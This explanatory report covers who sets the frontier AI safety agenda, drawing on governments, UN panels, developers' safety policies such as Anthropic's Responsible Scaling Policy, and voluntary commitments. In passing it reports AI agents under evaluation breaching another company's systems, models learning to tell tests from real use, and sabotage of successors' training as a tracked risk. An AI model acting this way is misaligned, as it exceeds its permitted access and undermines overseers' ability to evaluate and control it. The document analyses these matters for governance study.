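# Who sets the agenda for frontier AI safety: governments, international bodies and developers

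## What setting the agenda for frontier AI safety means

Setting the agenda for frontier AI safety means deciding, before any rule exists, which dangers from the most capable AI systems get attention and which remedies are considered. AI companies, national governments, scientific panels and the United Nations all take part. No single body has final authority, and much of the contest is over questions that look technical, such as what a safety test should measure or which results should hold back a release.

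The word "frontier" has no fixed boundary. It refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that use them, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for model size or training computation. Some existing rules do use a computing threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, point out that such thresholds may become less effective because developers can now improve performance by using more computation when a model answers rather than when it learns. The definition matters because it can determine which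 companies have any duties at all.

### The main risks and who has the evidence

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and broad social effects such as lost jobs. They call the social effects "systemic risks", but the EU AI Act uses that term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Discussion of frontier safety centres on severe misuse and loss of control.

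Misuse covers using AI for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks. In biology, the worry is that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that used to require training. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also report disagreement about how much this matters in practice, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures. The evidence of real use is firmer for cyberattacks. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI, although it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, classes such dangerous capabilities as low in probability and high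 in impact. There are few past cases of such dangers to count, so arguments about them depend on tests and judgement.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues apply the term only where nobody has a clear path to regaining control. They judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. By September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, was writing about a real incident. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The definition in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) requires only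 that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the two definitions do not come from opposing groups.

A few companies hold most of the evidence on these risks. Developers know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how a model did on internal tests, but they publish only part of this information. Bengio and colleagues accept that intellectual property and security justify withholding some of it, but note that secrecy can also conceal bad practice. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work to check it, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and companies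 have internal models more capable than the public ones.

Most governments start at a disadvantage to AI companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (July 2026) cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. The panel wrote that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation. Companies have less of an advantage on weapons, because states classify much of the relevant data.

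### Two ideas from political science

Many mid-twentieth-century studies of power looked only at who prevailed when a decision came up. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power also lies in preventing issues from coming up for decision. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they used the term "nondecision-making" for the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

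The UN panel's mandate covers AI "in the non-military domain", so its reports to governments leave out military AI, whatever the members think of the danger. An exclusion like this may protect somebody's interest or may leave the subject to another forum, and researchers can't tell which from the wording alone. In *Nondecisions and Power*, first published in 1975, Debnam objected that the idea of a nondecision is suggestive but not a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions can meet any demand the idea raises. The objection has force where nobody can identify when an issue disappeared. It matters less for the UN panel, because a written mandate is a decision that researchers can trace.

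John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* deals with the opposite case, how an issue gets onto the agenda. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the theory as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, remedies that people inside and outside government have worked out, and political conditions. An issue advances when a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and somebody joins the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this "policy entrepreneurs", who put time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. People often develop remedies before there is a problem to attach them to, which favours whoever has a remedy ready.

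In 2024 California's legislators had identified a problem and had a bill to address it, but the governor vetoed the bill. In Kingdon's terms, political will was missing. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) attributes the veto to intense lobbying by technology companies. By December 2025 California had binding rules, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) they drew on safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on how they will assess and limit severe risks.

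The theory fits many cases partly because it is loose. DeLeo and colleagues acknowledge criticism that scholars who apply it use the same terms without sharing definitions. *Looking through a policy window* reports that little is known about agenda-setting for AI in particular. Both ideas are more useful for finding the right questions than for proving who has power.

### Four questions, and a test for help with biological weapons

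To compare a company's policy, a law and a summit fairly, a reader can ask who named the risk, who chose the test or measure, who decides what is enough, and who can change or enforce that decision.

A developer that wants to know whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon can run an uplift study. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. A realistic task could breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so volunteers often work on a harmless substitute, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

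Many parties have identified this risk. States outlawed biological weapons by treaty decades before large AI models existed. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit cited the misuse of frontier AI, and developers included the risk in their own policies.

Developers largely choose the tests. They pick the stand-in task, the volunteers and the baseline, all of which affect the result. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, while a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. The earlier studies had few participants, who may not have been representative, and the models have since improved. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring score is now weaker evidence of safety.

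Developers also decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against this kind of misuse, and each applied its own capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger protection. The companies did not always require proof that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI described its step as precautionary, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. Another company or a government might have set a different threshold on the same evidence.

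A developer can change its own safety threshold unless a law or contract prevents it. A legislature can attach penalties to a threshold, but it rarely has the test data.

### Five kinds of process

The answers vary with the kind of process in which people settle them.

| Process | Who takes part | What happens when a promise is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer, sometimes with outside advisers | Critics object and trust may suffer; the company can also rewrite the policy |
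| Promise to a government | Companies and one or more governments | Governments can apply public pressure but no legal penalty |
| Co-regulation | Legislators set the duty; officials, companies and outside experts work out a detailed code | A regulator can penalise a breach of the duty in the law; a company outside the code must show compliance another way |
| Statute | Legislators, officials and courts, with companies and campaigners lobbying | Public authorities can seek fines or court orders |
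| Intergovernmental forum | States, often with scientists and companies as guests | Other states can protest; a treaty binds its parties, but enforcement may be weak |

Company policies include the 2023 safety policy that Anthropic developed with the evaluation organisation METR. The EU AI Act and its code of practice are an example of co-regulation. Summits such as Bletchley Park are intergovernmental forums, and their declarations are not binding. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a treaty, which *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes as legally binding but lacking a robust mechanism for reporting on or enforcing compliance.

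Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised, among other things, to publish safety protocols, but the commitments carry no penalty for companies that don't. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen signatories had not.

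Bachrach and Baratz would hesitate to call such a commitment an exercise of power. They hold that one party has power over another only when their aims conflict and the weaker party complies under threat of a sanction it fears. Without that threat, they call the relationship influence. They count withheld rewards as sanctions too, so a government that could take its contracts elsewhere might still have power over a company that had signed nothing enforceable. But Rost's (2026) comparison of six governance arrangements, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems. This gives little weight to the binding rules that the EU, California and New York had already adopted.

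Passing a law does not prove that a government set the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept. All of them pass, but the president has gained no power over Congress. The same doubt applies to laws that draw on developers' own safety frameworks. Legislators may have adopted the frameworks because they thought them effective, though Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well such practices work. They may also have chosen the frameworks because companies would not fight them. Telling these explanations apart requires the drafting history as well as the final text.

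### Milestones, 2023 to 2026

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first frontier safety policy.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit issue a declaration on risks at the frontier of AI.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes the state's first frontier AI safety bill.
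- January 2025: Researchers publish the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- July 2026: The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appears, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- September 2026: The UN panel publishes its brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.
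- November 2026: The World Internet Conference publishes its assessment of 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI.

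## Anthropic's safety policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The idea came partly from outside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed and pitched the idea with METR in 2023.

The ninth version of Anthropic's safety policy, numbered 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December. Since 2023, Anthropic itself has named the risks, chosen the tests, judged the results and changed the rules, and it has published much of the record.

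### How the original policy worked

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described the original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. They worked in three steps:

1. Anthropic defined a capability threshold, such as enough skill in biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, and tested its models against it.
2. If a model exceeded the threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards.
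3. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 safeguards protected against misuse, mainly for chemical and biological weapons, and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without Anthropic's controls. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such capable models would be like.

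The early policy also contained rules that an outsider could check. Anthropic had to run its full tests every three months and keep a safety margin large enough that a model's effective computing power could grow sixfold before the model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that it had missed some of these requirements. One round of tests was three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

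Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic said it dropped fixed tests because they go out of date and can miss new dangers. The change also made the policy harder for outsiders to enforce, because it is easier to dispute whether an argument is good enough than whether a date was missed.

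The pause had an exception from the beginning, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it promised to press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many readers took the pause to be binding, and Williams and Freund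 fault Anthropic for failing to correct them.

### What Anthropic wanted the policy to achieve

Anthropic wanted its safety policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, so that teams would build certain safeguards sooner because nobody could launch a model without them. It also hoped for a "race to the top" among rivals, in which companies adopted each other's safeguards and the best practices became industry standards or law.

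Anthropic also expected the thresholds to persuade people. If tests showed a model could help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would add its own safeguards and take the evidence to other companies and governments. No single company could probably implement some of the later safeguards alone, and Anthropic hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better safeguards. It developed classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and switched on ASL-3 protection in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. This sequence is consistent with a race to the top, but it does not show how much Anthropic influenced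 the others. Governments were also asking companies for safety policies in late 2023, and the Seoul commitments gave their signatories another reason to write one.

The claim about safeguards needs a large qualification because of a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). From May 2025 until April 2026, the biological weapons classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. The search therefore found little sign of misuse.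 But the gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible.

Anthropic wrote that other hopes had failed. The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but uncertainty about the risk was a weak argument to take to a government. It also wrote that governments had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth.

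### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the implied promise that the company would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky called this the biggest change in it.

The company's main argument was that if one developer stops to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argued that the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that its own highest security standard was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. That standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. Williams and Freund add that when crossing a threshold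 places enormous burdens on a company, the company has a motive not to admit that it has crossed one.

Anthropic therefore split its promises into two lists: what it planned to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thought every frontier developer should do. The table summarises both lists as they stand in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
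|---|---|---|
| A model gives significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training | Keep protection at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more dangerous as a result |
| A model can stand in for the rare experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protection to more uses and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level theft |
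| AI systems have enough access and ability to commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Describe the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| AI automates research or dramatically speeds it up | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

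Under its old policy, Anthropic committed that at higher capability levels it would have security against state-level theft, which RAND calls Security Level 4. Anthropic now only recommends this level of security to the industry.

Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. If it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay its models in the meantime. None of these promises covers a close race in which some competitors are careless,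 the situation that was Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic offered more information in place of the pause. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its overall judgement of the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes non-binding goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways around the classifiers that would match or beat everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison that Anthropic ran itself.

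Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have caused a scandal and publishing a worrying report will not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. In Anthropic's favour, they accept that rivals pose a real problem, doubt that the company would ever have paused, and prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

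The old exception makes the change smaller than it first appears, but the two policies still differ. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. This shifts the burden of justification from Anthropic to those who want it to do more.

### Which risks are on the list

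Version 3.0 also changed the dangers that the policy covers. Anthropic added "high-stakes sabotage", in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets manipulates, for example, how its successors are trained. It split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a full category.

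Anthropic did not explain the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to believe these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The company says it addresses other harms elsewhere, for instance in its usage rules. Even so, the removal of cyber operations is hard to reconcile with the fact that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI for attacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, understood the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own but still found the omission odd.

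This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by keeping an issue from coming up for decision, although a reader can see the change by comparing two public documents. As a result, a danger outside the list has no threshold in the policy, and Anthropic need not include it in the Risk Report's judgement of overall risk.

### The automated research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for automated research because the company worries that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that all the other dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

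Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled only if a single year brings about that much. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

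Anthropic adjusted this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July version excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found that point difficult to define. This explanation is plausible, but the company made the July change a week before the cut-off date for the report in which it would apply the definition, 15 July.

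In that report, published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the judgement using a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that catastrophic risk from the models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but that it was plausible they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

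On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, who compared successive versions of the company's stock market prospectus, Anthropic based this decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the first was only about Mythos 5.2.

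Under the 2023 design, Anthropic had to have the matching safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, or stop. In November 2026 Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. The policy commits the company to the security projects, logs and assessments in its own plan. Anthropic must also get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the company has cut important information from the public version. It is unclear whether this requirement applies yet, because Anthropic based its decision on future models.

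### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

The other two leading developers also leave room to adjust their safeguards according to what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. The company describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

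OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three for an outsider to check, because it requires an announcement and a comparison with a named standard of protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. A weakness of all three clauses is that each company can treat the others' behaviour as a reason to do less without outside agreement.

The companies also track different dangers. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's includes cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Both kept cyber risks, which Anthropic dropped. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that they share capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards and conditions for halting. Within that structure, each company is free to set its own thresholds.

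The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, tries to narrow these differences. Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes technical guidance on evaluations and safeguards, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This can spread good methods quickly, but the forum cannot make a member adopt a threshold or hold back a model.

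### The case for developers leading

Developers know their systems best because they see a model's abilities first and can test it without the safeguards applied to ordinary users. METR could assess the pace of research at Anthropic only because the company gave it extensive private data.

Developers can also act quickly. Anthropic published its first thresholds before the Bletchley Park summit and switched on ASL-3 protection before California had binding rules. Developers can correct mistakes too, whereas a legislature that wrote the 2023 thresholds into law might have locked in tests that stopped being informative within two years.

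In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that a leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field.

All of this supports letting developers propose rules and run tests. It gives much less support for letting them decide what is safe enough, because no outside body can use the policy to make Anthropic justify a decision, answer questions about it and change course. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final judgement on each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal oversight role, normally learn of the decision afterwards.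 The decision needs their approval only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

Anthropic has opened some of this process to outsiders. The trust can now demand an external review and must approve the choice of reviewer. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk in February 2026. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to change anything after such a finding.

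Reviewers also do not fully control what the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster. Withholding it for that reason may be good for safety, and it also protects a commercial advantage. Readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered without seeing the evidence.

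Public pressure is another possible check. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, released the day before the company's stock market launch. The Center for AI Safety, which employs Hiscott and Hendrycks, organised the statement. On the day of the launch, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). The company told Nolan that it remained true to its vision and to a race to the top on safety. It went ahead with the launch and raised over $81 billion.

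The stock market launch did lead to one disclosure under legal pressure. Zinner learned from the prospectus that Anthropic had met its research threshold, and could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face legal claims, which gives them a strong reason to be candid there. However, securities law protects investors and does not require a safety decision to be right for everyone else.

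Anthropic accepts much of the objection. It wrote in version 3.4 of its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

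## Company promises to governments in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first safety policy, the White House announced that seven AI companies had made a joint set of safety promises. The British and South Korean governments announced similar promises from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In both cases, officials brought the companies together and publicised the result, but the companies kept control of testing their models.

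### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the eight promises. Each company would:

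1. have staff and outsiders "red-team" its models, which means attacking them to find flaws;
2. work towards sharing information about dangers with other companies and governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests;
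7. prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House commitments required red-teamers to consider biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, and bias. But the companies would design the tests, drawing on independent experts, and nobody set a level of danger at which a company had to hold back a model. The companies also promised some things they had reason to do anyway, such as building AI that detects cancer.

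In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which the White House illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind its rivals could therefore release a new model without having to report on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

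The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the company promises.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

The White House created no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

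The paper gives the number of signatories as both 15 and 16. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and Apple signed later. The researchers scored all 16 companies, making 480 separate judgements. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not use leaks or press reports. A company with an excellent programme against insider threats would therefore score the same as a company with no programme if it had never mentioned its programme in public. Only the sixth promise, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so on most of the other indicators a company that scored 0 may have kept its promise without disclosing it.

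The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the sixteen scores averaged 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Elsewhere the same paper gives this average as 22.9%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the table of scores but is listed among the eleven zeros in the text.

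Companies can have good reasons for a low score on model weights. Describing their defences can help an attacker, and some signatories develop few models, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept both points but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably reveal more without harm.

Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, but that figure is inflated because half of them make no audio or image models and automatically received full credit. The other eight averaged 84%.

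Public reporting is the most informative category, because a company that promises to publish and then publishes nothing has usually broken its promise. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all signed in July 2023, got credit for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven may have had no model within the scope of the promise, but the contrast still suggests that companies are most willing to publish information that helps them sell their products.

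The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether the promises changed any company's behaviour. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group scored higher because the promises fitted their business practices better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places.

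### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments were easier to check. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company could adequately reduce it. The framework also had to include how the company chose the thresholds, examples of intolerable situations, and what the company would do if a model reached a threshold.

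The signatories also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, a promise that had no equivalent in Washington.

The companies wrote the thresholds. They were supposed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to approve the result. The text does not list the severe risks, so each company could decide which dangers needed a threshold. Each company also judged whether the remaining risk was low enough to go ahead. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies' deadline did not depend on that work.

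Two other clauses gave the companies more discretion. The first let them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, though they should still share it with trusted actors such as their home governments. The second let them change their approach to any of the eight paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise not to deploy, if they published the change and their reasons.

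The Seoul signatories also endorsed a list of "best practices" that closely follows the eight White House promises. This extended the American list to companies such as Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China.

### Who has published a framework

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) began with sixteen signatories. Officials added more in February 2025, and there are now twenty. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of them have published a safety framework. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, joined after the summit, so only ten of the original sixteen have published one.

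| | Framework published | Related document only | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's fullest count dates from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that two of the missing companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not published a framework by 3 June 2026.

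A published framework doesn't always contain what the company promised. Soon after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original sixteen had missed at least part of the commitment. In METR's December comparison, only six of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. These belonged to Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, six of the twenty signatories. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

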